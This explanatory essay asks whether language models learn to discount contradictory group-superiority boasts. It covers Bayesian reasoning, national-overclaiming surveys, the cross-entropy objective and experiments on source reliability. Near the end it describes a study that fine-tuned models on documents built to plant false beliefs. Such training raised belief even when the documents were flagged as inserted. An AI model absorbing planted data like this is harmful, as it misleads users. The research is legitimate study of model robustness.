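# Do language models learn that contradictory human claims cannot all be true?

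## The question, and what would count as an answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of writing by people who contradict each other. Some of these contradictions follow a pattern. For example, ten peoples might each have a library of books whose writers all claim that their own people are the best of the ten. A group-superiority claim is a statement of this kind, that one's own nation, people, faith or party is better than all others. A model that learns from all ten libraries might discount such claims, or it might just repeat them in the proportions in which they occur. Which of these happens is an empirical question that is harder to test than it seems.

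Someone who read all ten libraries could work out something that none of the books contains. If "best" means the same everywhere, at most one people can be the best, so at least nine of the ten claims are false. Such claims are jointly impossible, meaning they cannot all be true, whatever the facts are. Even a reader who knows nothing about the peoples' farms, ships or laws can conclude that such claims are true at most 10% of the time.

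### What a boast is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a single boast should move the reader. Assume that exactly one of the ten peoples is the best and that the reader has no other information, so that each starts at 10%. Let t be the probability that a people makes the claim if it is the best, and f the probability that it makes the claim if it is not. Then

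P(best, given the claim) = 0.10 × t / (0.10 × t + 0.90 × f)

If t and f are equal, they cancel and the probability stays at 10%. If the best people would make the claim 95% of the time (t) and any other people 80% of the time (f), the formula gives 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.72), or about 11.7%. For the claim to raise the probability to 50%, f would have to fall to about 10.6%, so roughly nine in ten of the other peoples would have to not make it.

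Even the small gain to 11.7% disappears once the reader opens the other nine libraries. Whichever people is the best, the reader should expect one true boast and nine false ones. The ten boasts together therefore give no reason to favour any people over the others, and each people's probability of being the best returns to 10%.

A reader who reasons this way has made a meta-level correction, which means they trust all claims of a certain kind less because of how those claims arise or conflict, without first working out which one is true.

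People sometimes conclude too much from the correction. One of several contradictory claims may still be true. In the example, one people is the best by assumption, so a reader who rejected all ten boasts would be wrong about that one. The correction also doesn't show that the ten peoples are equal. Other evidence, such as harvest records or death rates, can raise the probability of one claim far above 10%, and the argument gives no reason to ignore it. Finally, the claims contradict each other only if they share a standard, which real boasts seldom state. If one people means that it has the best sailors and another means that it is the most devout, both may be right.

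### Do people make such claims?

The libraries are invented, but psychologists have measured a similar case. Zaromb and colleagues (2018), in *We Made History*, asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what percentage their own country had contributed to world history. The averages for the 35 countries added up to 1,156%. With nearly 200 countries, the average share should be a little over half a percent, as Scientific American pointed out in *Which Countries Are the Stars of World History?* Singal (2018), in *"National narcissism" is rife*, reports averages of 60.8% in Russia, 54.6% in the United Kingdom and 53.9% in India at the high end, and 11.3% in Switzerland at the low end. American students averaged 29.6%, which put them in the lower half. Each country's sample came from a single university, so these are not true national averages.

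*National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys*, a critique of the study, raises a decent objection to the headline number. The students may not have understood that they were dividing up a fixed total. The study's researchers left the question vague on purpose and offered no "don't know" option. Students who took "contribution" to mean something like "importance on a scale of 0 to 100" did not contradict each other.

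A later survey goes some way towards answering this. Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019), in *Competing national memories of World War II*, asked people from eight former Allied countries how much of the victory their own country was responsible for, and the answers totalled 309%. They then asked the same people to divide the credit among all eight countries and "other countries", so that each person's figures had to sum to 100. The shares that people gave their own country still totalled 191%. Much of the excess therefore came from the form of the question, but a real conflict remained after the researchers had fixed the standard and forced the arithmetic. (Roediger and colleagues put the total for the earlier 35-country survey at 1,027%, not 1,156%. Either figure is about ten times too large.)

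The same data suggest that discounting every claim equally is not enough. Russians gave the Soviet Union 64% of the credit even in the stricter version, while people from the other ten countries in the survey, three of them former Axis powers, gave it about 20% on average. People from the ten countries other than the United States, including Russia, gave the United States more, at 27%. Yet Roediger and colleagues also quote the British historian Richard Overy, who wrote in 1997 that few would now dispute that the Soviet effort was the most important factor in Germany's defeat. The Russian figure may well be too high, but it may also be closer to the truth than the outsiders' figure, and the contradiction alone can't show which is closer.

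These surveys measure claims to importance, which are not quite claims to be the best, but they do bear on f, the rate at which people make the claim when it is false. In *Collective Narcissism*, 2,898 Americans estimated their home state's share of American history, and the state averages summed to 907%; people from elsewhere rated the same states much lower. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a further study in which people overclaimed even for fictitious territories, which national pride can hardly explain. If people exaggerate the importance of whichever region they know most about, their exaggeration is very weak evidence about the region itself.

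### The correction is old text too

People noticed the pattern long before anyone surveyed it. In the fifth century BC, Herodotus wrote in his *Histories* that people offered a choice of all the world's customs would examine them and "end by preferring their own". As evidence, he told a story about the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers. Darius then asked the Callatians, an Indian people who did eat them, what payment would persuade them to burn theirs. Both groups refused in horror. Herodotus concluded that only a madman would mock such customs. It is less clear whether he also thought all customs equally good. *Tolerance or Relativism?*, a scholarly discussion of the passage, finds no hint in Herodotus of which custom would be right for everyone, but allows that he may have recorded the variety of customs without thinking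 it desirable.

In 1906 the American sociologist William Graham Sumner popularised a name for the pattern, ethnocentrism, which Ludwig Gumplowicz had used in print by 1879. Sumner collected examples from the Caribs to the Chinese ministry of education and observed that every modern state regarded itself as the leader of civilisation and all others as inferior. The contradiction between such claims shows only that they cannot all be true, but Sumner held that the belief "we are good and others are bad" is never true. He also wrote freely of "savages" and "half-civilized peoples", so a model can learn both the criticism of ethnocentrism and the habit of ranking peoples from the same book.

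This makes models harder to test. If a chatbot says that every nation thinks it is the best and that we should doubt such claims, it may have drawn that conclusion from thousands of conflicting boasts. It may just as well have learned the remark from Herodotus, Sumner or one of the many later writers who made it. The second case is a recited correction, meaning one that the model repeats because its training text states it.

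### What a model could believe

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, they train a model to predict what comes next in existing documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant with a set manner and values, largely by reinforcing some replies in sample dialogues and discouraging others. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes a base model as able to simulate a vast range of characters, and post-training as refining one of them, the Assistant.

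A model's default voice is what it says when nobody has assigned it a speaker or a viewpoint, and it has to be distinguished from what the model says in character. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas imagined an encyclopedia in which each article was written by one of several authors with conflicting beliefs. He generated 10,000 short documents on that plan and trained a small language model on them. The model's internal state came to encode which type of author had written a document, and with the right prompt the model imitated that type. It learned each type's views even though the corpus as a whole was contradictory. So a model's ability to write a good patriotic speech for each of the ten peoples shows only that it can tell them apart, not that it has learned that their claims cannot all be true.

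Whether anything in a model should be called a "belief" is still disputed, but researchers measure at least three things under that name. The simplest is output probability, or how likely the model is to produce or endorse a statement. A more demanding measure is whether the model's answers stay consistent when the wording and context change. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, uses this measure, and larger models passed its consistency checks more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly infers a hidden state from replies to many prompts. Its experiments indicate that the probabilities a model states in words measure that state fairly well, especially in highly capable models.

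The third place to look is inside the network, where researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The probe's answer can differ from the model's output. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that when probes did better than outputs, it was often because they expressed uncertainty more accurately, not because the model held a confident right answer and gave a wrong one.

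*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that an internal representation should meet four conditions to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the model relies on it. A model that gives each of the ten peoples' boasts a probability of 60% fails the coherence condition, because the probabilities add up to 600% when at most one boast can be true.

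### Five outcomes and how to tell them apart

If the ten libraries are equal in size, a model that only matched frequencies would name each people 10% of the time, which is also the right answer by Bayes' rule. The two answers differ only when some peoples write more than others. So suppose people A produces 55% of the boasts and the other nine produce 5% each. Suppose also that "best" means "best at farming" in every library, and that scattered harvest records together show that people G is in fact the best. The tester then asks the model to say, in its default voice, which people is the best.

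| Outcome | Answer | Change that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching | A 55% of the time, each other people 5% | Raise A's share of the boasts to 73%, and the answer "A" rises to 73% |
| Siding with the majority | A nearly always | Nothing moves until another people writes more than A; then the answer flips |
| Finding the true answer | G | Alter the harvest records, and the answer follows them |
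| Meta-level correction | About 10% for each people if the records are missing | The volume of boasting makes no difference, and a new people's boast gets the same discount |
| Recited correction | The same as for meta-level correction | Remove the passages that state the correction, and the discount goes away |

The natural starting assumption is that a language model reproduces claims about as often as they appear in its training text, since this is roughly what the training objective rewards. An early forum post, *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, compared GPT-3 to a library, which can hold two books that contradict each other, and guessed that the model would choose at random between two equally common versions of a text.

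*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022) describes a small experiment that supports the idea. Researchers trained models from scratch on texts by simulated authors, each of whom ranked some items consistently. The models' confidence in a sentence roughly tracked the share of authors who accepted it, which can produce contradictions even when every author is consistent. If one author ranks three items A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Further training on text the models had generated reduced such inconsistencies. The language was artificial and very simple, and the paper leaves open how far the result applies to large models.

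A model can both find the true answer and make the meta-level correction. An ideal reader would discount the boasts, consult the harvest records and answer G. To see the discount by itself, a tester has to remove the records or ask about qualities for which no records exist. The tester also needs a control, such as people A's statement that its river floods in spring, which no other library disputes. A model that has learned to doubt boasts should still accept that statement. If its trust in the statement falls too, the model has learned a general reluctance to commit itself.

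Meta-level correction and recited correction are the hardest pair to separate, because the answers can be word for word the same. A tester who controls the training text can delete every passage that states the correction, or invent a new kind of conflicting claim that nobody has written a warning about. Outsiders testing a finished commercial model usually can't delete passages or search all the training data, and post-training adds another source of modest, even-handed phrases. Testing the base model avoids the effects of post-training. Training a model only on historical text removes modern commentary, but any cutoff after the fifth century BC could still leave in similar commentary by Herodotus.

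## What the training objective rewards

In pretraining, a model's score depends on one thing, the probability that it gave to the words that actually came next in the text. Researchers call this score the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

L(q) = the average of −log q(x) over texts x drawn from p

where p is the distribution of the training text, meaning how often each text occurs in it, and q is the model's own distribution. With logarithms to base 2 the loss comes out in bits. A model that gave the actual continuation 50% pays 1 bit, one that gave it 25% pays 2 bits, and one that gave it one chance in a thousand pays almost 10. Training adjusts the model to lower the average. Nothing in the formula refers to whether x is true.

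The loss has two parts. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard identity:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p, q) is the cross-entropy. H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect predictor, and training can't change it. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits added to the loss because the model's probabilities differ from those of the text. D is never negative and is zero only if q equals p, so a model reaches the lowest possible loss only by reproducing the distribution of its training text. This also applies after any given opening. If 30% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with a certain word, the best predictor gives that word a probability of 30%.

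Real models don't reach this minimum, and Kalai and colleagues note that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data. But they give a simple reason to expect models to get the overall frequencies about right. Take all the statements to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If their total probability is higher than their share of the training text, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would lower the loss, so training should remove the gap. A model without such gaps is calibrated, like a forecaster when it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. But the loss calibrates a model against text, so its probability for a claim can closely match how often people write it and still be a terrible estimate of whether it is true. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect base models to replicate some of the factual errors in their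 training text. They also point out that post-training can pull a model away from this optimum, so what follows applies primarily to base models.

### A thousand boasts

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 claims of group superiority, each made by a member of the group it favors. Of these, 500 favor group A, 300 favor B and 200 favor C. When the text names the speaker's group, the best predictor assigns that group 100% probability and incurs no loss. When nothing in the text reveals the speaker's group, it assigns 50% to A, 30% to B and 20% to C. The table compares this prediction with some alternatives.

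| Prediction with the speaker unknown | A | B | C | "None of them" | Average loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 1.49 bits |
| Even split | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 1.58 bits |
| Siding with the majority | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 3.34 bits |
| Mostly rejecting all three | 15% | 9% | 6% | 70% | 3.22 bits |

An ideal reader who knew only that one of the three peoples is the best would give each an equal probability. This even split has a loss about a tenth of a bit higher per claim than frequency matching, so training pushes the model away from it. Favoring A raises the loss far more, because the loss is then 6.6 bits on each of the 500 claims made for B or C. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a coverage metric because a low loss requires a model to give probability to as much of the text as possible,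 including the parts that contradict each other.

The answers a user sees also depend on a setting called temperature (T), which changes the probabilities when the program picks a word. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the answers become 65.8% A, 23.7% B and 10.5% C. At T = 0.1 the model outputs A 99.4% of the time, and as T approaches zero it always outputs A. So at low temperatures, a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly can appear to support only the view of whichever group wrote the most.

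Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect. At T = 2 the split is 41.5/32.2/26.3, and higher values bring it closer to a third each, which is the ideal reader's answer. The model approaches that answer without discounting any of the claims, since the same setting would also flatten its answer about when A's river floods.

The answer "none of them" has zero probability in this text, so no temperature can produce it, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. (A real network gives every string some tiny probability, but training on these claims drives it down.) If we add 100 passages in which somebody replies "none of them, every people says that", the answer's probability becomes 100/1,100, or 9.1%, at T = 1 and 2.6% at T = 0.5. The model would be repeating the correction according to its frequency in the text, as it does with every other answer.

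Context can change that figure a lot. If the sceptical passages come mostly from reference works, and a user's question reads like the opening of a reference article, the best predictor assigns the sceptical reply a probability much higher than 9%. A base model's default reply therefore depends partly on what kind of document the question resembles.

### Learning about the speakers

In the example, knowing the speaker reduces the loss from 1.49 bits per claim to zero. A model could achieve this by storing three facts, one for each people. For thousands of nations, churches, parties and football clubs, it would need a long list, which it could replace with the single rule that speakers praise their own group. The rule also covers groups that never appeared in training. After the words "We of people D know that the best people are the", the rule predicts D, while a stored list has no entry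 for D. The loss therefore rewards learning the rule.

*Language Models as Agent Models* describes something similar in real text. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, whose writers contradict each other about what is worth buying. One unit in the network came to track the reviewer's attitude. It predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, although the network had not been given any star ratings. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. Learning to represent a reviewer's attitude is different from learning which products are good.

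Once a language model correctly predicts a claimant's boast, disbelieving the boast does not lower the loss on that sentence any further. The model can therefore learn what claimants tend to say without learning to discount their boasts, which an ideal reader would do.

The training objective can reward a model for learning whether a claim is true when later text depends on the answer. For example, a chronicle might quote a general's boast that nobody can beat his army and then describe the battle. A model that took such boasts at face value would predict too many victories, and training would correct it. Later text seldom depends in this way on whether a group's claim to be "the best people" is true.

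Andreas draws a stronger conclusion in a footnote to the same paper. If the authors in a corpus hold incompatible beliefs, he sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. In his view, the model encodes beliefs only for the individual authors it imitates in a given context. He infers this from the training objective and a toy experiment. The objective doesn't guarantee that a model will form a general view, but large models may form one anyway.

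### When a model can beat the people it imitates

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model that only imitates people can outperform them. In their setup, several experts answer questions, a randomly chosen expert supplies each training answer, and the model minimises the cross-entropy. By the argument above, the ideal model's distribution is then the average of the experts' distributions. When sampled at T = 1, its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score.

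Low temperature changes the result because it replaces the average with something like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always giving the most probable answer would beat every expert. (Their proofs use a slightly different temperature formula, with the same limit at zero.) So the vote has to be right more often than the best expert, which depends on how the experts' mistakes are distributed.

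Suppose a model is trained on the answers of ten experts to questions with ten possible answers each. Each expert knows a different one of ten subjects and guesses at random in the other nine. On any question, the expert who knows the subject contributes 10 percentage points to the right answer, and the other nine spread their 90 points evenly over all ten answers. The right answer therefore gets 19% and each wrong one 9%. At T = 1 the model is right 19% of the time, as often as each expert, while near T = 0 it is almost always right.

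Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated below 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The training data did not include board images, the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players below 1,000 and below 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. The gain came mainly from a small number of positions. Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the theory, since a weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

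The model capped at 1,500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked variety, since the players in that dataset differed less in the moves they made in common positions. They think a player rated 1,000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1,500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000. Voting can't supply knowledge that all the voters lack, though it can cancel scattered mistakes.

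Group-superiority claims badly violate the condition because their errors are not independent. If A is not the best people, its 500 boasts all repeat the same mistake. If the ten experts are replaced with members of ten peoples, nobody guesses at random, because each speaker names his own people. The vote is a ten-way tie if every people has written the same amount. Otherwise, the people that has written the most wins. Excluding each speaker's vote for his own people might help, but no temperature setting does that. The remaining votes could still share an error, as outsiders' low estimates of the Soviet contribution to the Second World War may have done.

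### Routes other than voting

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways for a model to outdo its sources. One is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, the model relies on whoever knows the subject, and in skill generalization, it combines facts that no single source had together. To study all three, the researchers built a fictional world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it.

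In the denoising experiment, each expert made independent random errors. Even when every expert had only 20% of the facts right, a model trained on data from 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote can fail.

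Skill selection can work despite shared misconceptions, provided that people write more about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both at T = 1 only if

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

where r is how well an expert answers a given question and g is the share of the text on that question that the expert writes. In their experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy from experts who each knew as little as 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

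This condition gives opposite results for different statements about the same people. Suppose A's members write 90% of the text about A and outsiders write 10%, so that the difference in g is 0.8. If the members are right about when A's river floods 95% of the time and outsiders 60%, the product is 0.35 × 0.8 = +0.28, and relying on the members improves accuracy. Now suppose that A is not the best people, and that members get this right 5% of the time and outsiders 70%. The product is then −0.65 × 0.8 = −0.52. The people who write most about A's rank are also the most biased about it. Selection would favour the truth only if comparisons between peoples came mostly from writers who had studied several carefully. Some do, but many come from patriots.

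Skill generalization is more promising, because a meta-level correction also needs facts from several libraries. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on facts such as "X died in Y" and "Z governs Y", then asked it who governs the place where X died. No expert knew both facts. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it was allowed to write out the intermediate step first, it answered over 60% correctly.

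Their explanation assumes a preference for simple solutions. A model can memorise every combined fact it sees, or it can store the single facts and learn to chain them. Chaining becomes simpler once the combined facts in the training text outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, which accounts for learning to chain. The model in the experiment had seen 80,000 worked examples of such chains.

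The analogy with the ten libraries is imperfect because the experts in this experiment made no errors, so their facts were consistent and never had to be weighed against each other. To make the correction, a model would have to compare conflicting boasts and conclude something about all of them. Text on other subjects might supply worked examples, such as court reports in which witnesses contradict each other, or three shops that each advertise the lowest prices in town. The jump from 34% to over 60% also suggests that a model might draw the conclusion when it lists the claims side by side but miss it when it answers at once. This evidence doesn't establish that models make the correction, but of the three routes, only this one could produce the correction itself.

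### Does compression favour the truth?

More generally, some writers expect training to favour truth because true statements support each other and a false one doesn't fit in with the rest. Kelly gives the popular version of this argument in *AIs Want to Be Honest*. Textbooks, maps, novels and passing remarks all agree that London is the capital of England, so a model gives that fact more weight and uses it to judge others.

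Prediction is linked to compression because a model that predicts the boasts at 1.49 bits each could also store them in 1.49 bits each. Lowering the loss therefore means finding a shorter code for the text. Under the minimum description length principle, the best theory of some data minimises the combined length of the theory and the data encoded with its help. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) applies this principle to a corpus that gives every mathematical problem one right and one wrong answer. The right answers all follow from a few compact rules. If the wrong answers are random slips, a learner has to memorise them one by one, so the false half of the corpus takes more bits to encode, and an ideal learner should give the right answers more probability.

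The advantage disappears if the errors follow a simple rule. Someone who always expands a(b + c) as ab + c is wrong nearly every time, but the false rule is about as short as the true one, so compression favours neither. By this argument, training rewards consistency, and it rewards truth only where the errors follow no simple rule. The argument also describes an idealised learner. Krestnikov now keeps it only as motivation, because two experiments designed to confirm it measured something else.

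Boasts are about as systematic as falsehoods can be, since one short rule generates all of them. A learner faced with two conflicting sets of answers also has to encode which set each document follows, which can take many bits when nothing in the document indicates the set. With boasts, the speaker's nationality usually indicates it. Given the rule and the speaker, encoding the 1,000 claims takes no further bits, so adding the observation that at most one of the three peoples can be the best would not shorten the code.

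Kelly's point about mutual support has the same problem. A's boast fits well with A's histories, songs and schoolbooks. It conflicts only with other peoples' libraries, and a model can separate those by author. London is an easier case because hardly any library names another city as the capital of England.

Sceptics of the compression argument say that a training corpus is a jumble of conflicting, unreliable opinions, and that learning to imitate each one convincingly does nothing to make a model combine them into one coherent picture. The usual reply is that much of the corpus isn't opinion. Log files, research papers and industry reports all describe the same world, and the easiest way to predict many such records is to learn how that world works.

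## Experiments on learning which sources to trust

Harvest tables and research papers are better evidence about the world than boasts are, but the loss formula scores every document the same way. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) concludes that pretraining typically doesn't account for where a text comes from or when it was written. If that were strictly true, a model could hardly learn a meta-level correction, which is a judgement about a kind of source. However, several experiments suggest that ordinary training does teach models something about source reliability, meaning how often statements from a given kind of source are true.

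### Two meaningless tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave a model two sources that differed only in their track record. They took 4,000 famous people from a database and replaced most of their names with random strings, called aliases. Then they wrote "definitions" linking an alias to a person, each beginning with one of two tags that marked its source. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias. The tags were also random strings, so any difference in how the model treated them had to come from training.

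In stage one, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers. For example, if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". A definition with the other tag never matched the answers, and might identify abc as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. Definitions and questions were in separate documents, so a definition could help the model only if the model connected the two.

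Stage two used new people and new aliases. It contained definitions under both tags but no questions, so it did not reward the model for treating the tags differently. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched the definition more often if the definition had carried the reliable tag. They call this implicit meta-learning. It is meta-learning because the first stage changed what the model learned from the second, and implicit because nobody designed the training procedure to do that.

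Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as "small but significant". They averaged it over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases, and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model predicted the definitions under both tags about equally well, but it relied more on those under one tag when it answered questions. So a model that predicts every boast perfectly could, in principle, still rely on boasts less than on other statements.

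The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags, and the gap grew as the tags became more informative. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag was wrong 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions under the good tag than on true definitions under the bad one, so the source's general record outweighed the evidence about the particular alias.

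On the direct question about names, the model did better with a third tag, which it had never seen before stage two, than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, and the effect disappeared when they merged the two stages into one. The better score with the unfamiliar tag may mean that the experiment taught distrust of the bad tag, which is what matters for a meta-level correction, more than trust in the good one.

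The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size. It also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2, while results for T5, a model with a different design, were mixed. A small network trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed the effect weakly, so it does not depend on anything a model learns from ordinary text. The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

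### How a record could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues favour an explanation based on gradients. An example's gradient shows how training on it would change the model's parameters. After stage one, but before the model had seen the new definitions, the researchers compared each definition's gradient with the gradients of the matching questions and answers. These gradients were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. Training on a definition with that tag would therefore move the model further towards the matching answers than training on one with the unreliable tag.

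Earlier theoretical work suggests that training on small batches of examples encourages gradients to align. The effect did shrink as the batches grew, and it nearly disappeared when each batch held almost the whole dataset. But the model's overall performance also fell, so the test is inconclusive.

The model may instead store the two kinds of definition differently and learn to retrieve only the useful kind. The researchers trained a probe to tell, from the model's activity during a question, which tag had introduced the alias. The probe failed with the standard word order, so the model probably does not look up the tag when it answers. If the same holds for real text, a model could have absorbed less from unreliable sources without representing, when it answers, that they were unreliable, and probing it for a meta-level correction might find nothing.

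### Agreement with the majority

The good tag had a record of reliability because other documents confirmed the claims it marked. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied how a model chooses between two versions of a story when it has to rely on such agreement. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting biographies, with different birthplaces, universities, employers and other details. Each version appeared in five texts, all in the same style. For example, the first version might appear only in newspaper style and the second only in the style of a novel. After fine-tuning Llama 2 on the mixture, they counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the first version than to the second.

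| First version | Second version | First version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |

A model with no preference would favor each source 50% of the time, so these preferences are moderate, and they varied by subject. Models favored newspapers over novels 80% of the time on birth dates but only 55% on employers. The preference for newspapers remained when the researchers phrased the test sentences like a novel, and it was stronger in larger Pythia models. Two Chinese models showed similar preferences on Chinese text.

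Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because it tends to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they made up two sets of newspaper names and attributed conflicting biographies to them. For some of the people, they added biographies in a neutral style and varied how strongly these supported the first set of newspapers. The other people had only one biography from each set. When the two sets had equal support, the model showed no preference between them on this second group. As support for the first set grew, the model increasingly favoured that set, including on the second group.

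The model also learned a less obvious signal. When the source was always "Global News" and only the volume number differed, it came to prefer volumes on whichever side of 1,000 had agreed with the majority.

The same manipulation worked on preferences the model already had. Balanced support for newspapers and novels erased its preference for newspapers, and a ratio of 9:1 in favour of novels reversed it. This is fairly strong evidence that agreement can drive such preferences during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in pretraining because it would have been too expensive, so their explanation of how the preference for formal text originated remains a hypothesis.

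Agreement among writers is a decent guide to truth if their mistakes are independent. In this experiment, however, the extra support consisted of paraphrases of the same invented facts. Training on such paraphrases teaches a model to favour whatever people repeat most often.

Suppose again that people A produces 55% of the boasts and each of the other nine peoples produces 5%. On the question of rank, a text by one of A's writers agrees with about eleven times as many other texts as a text by one of D's writers. That ratio is higher than the 9:1 that led models to favour novels over newspapers. If a model learns its preferences in this way, it will favour A's writers, and the preference could spread to questions on which A and D have written equally often, such as who started a border war. Frequency matching would at least give the two sides' answers to that question equal weight.

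Libraries of equal size would remove this advantage, but that would not mean the model had made the correction. The preference score compares only two versions, so it would be 50% whether the model believed both boasts or doubted both.

### Groups of truthful speakers

No writer is right about everything, so a model that relied on one good source would still lack a general notion of truth. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model can get closer to such a notion by grouping sources. Writers who are usually right may share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The BBC and the New York Times might form one such group, which the paper calls a truthful persona. A model that recognises the persona can then predict true statements on subjects it has seen only some of the members write about.

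TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot-style model, on truthful answers to some of these questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% according to human graders. Training on ordinary trivia questions produced no such gain. On a separate set of misconceptions, however, the model improved only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may partly have learned to say no.

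For a cleaner test, the researchers trained a small model only on arithmetic equations. Each operator had two possible meanings, one of which they had picked at random as true. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false one subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gave 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Every equation began with a symbol for the agent who wrote it.

In one version, some agents used the true meanings at least 80% of the time for every operator and others at most 20%. In the other version, each agent was truthful about different operators, so there was no generally truthful group. The researchers then had the model complete equations in which an agent from the training data used an operator it had not used there. When there was a truthful group, the model favored the true answer for an agent who had been truthful about the other three operators. Without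 such a group, the model's answers showed no clear pattern. For the most truthful of these agents, they leaned towards the false answer, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about that operator.

The model learned which agents belong together, but only the researchers' labels made one group the "truthful" one. The researchers chose the true meanings at random, and the untruthful agents agreed with each other as well as the truthful ones did. By this standard, A's patriots would also form a persona, since they agree with each other about A's rank and much else.

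The persona account therefore predicts that models will have trouble learning the truth where no group of speakers is truthful about itself. If G really is the best people, G's writers are right to say so, but their boasts look like everyone else's. The writers most likely to form a truthful persona on this subject are those who doubt all the boasts, such as Herodotus and later scholars. A model that imitated them would give the right answer, but only by repeating their correction.

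### Have newer studies confirmed this?

Pythia, Llama 2 and Alpaca all date from 2023, and the arithmetic model had four layers. No published study appears to have replicated these experiments on a current frontier model, although studies from 2025 and 2026 cover related questions.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on documents that stated falsehoods and carried clear signs that they were false. One version opened with a notice that somebody had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something untrue. The models easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still increased the models' belief in the content. The signs weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods. So a chatbot that says patriots exaggerate may still have come to believe their exaggerations. In the experiment with the two tags, the bad source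 had a record of contradicting other documents, and a model may learn more from such a record than from a warning label.

Models also seem to treat some real sources as more credible than others. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models trained on both images and text have built-in expectations about the credibility of news outlets, and compares these with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The study covers only eight outlets and treats a match as agreement with one professional standard. A match would not show whether a model had learned from the outlets' records or from other people's opinions of them. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), models' ratings of outlets appeared to depend on framing and style as well as factual claims. Style is a poor guide to whether a boast is true, because an official national history can be formal, correctly spelled and entirely one-sided.

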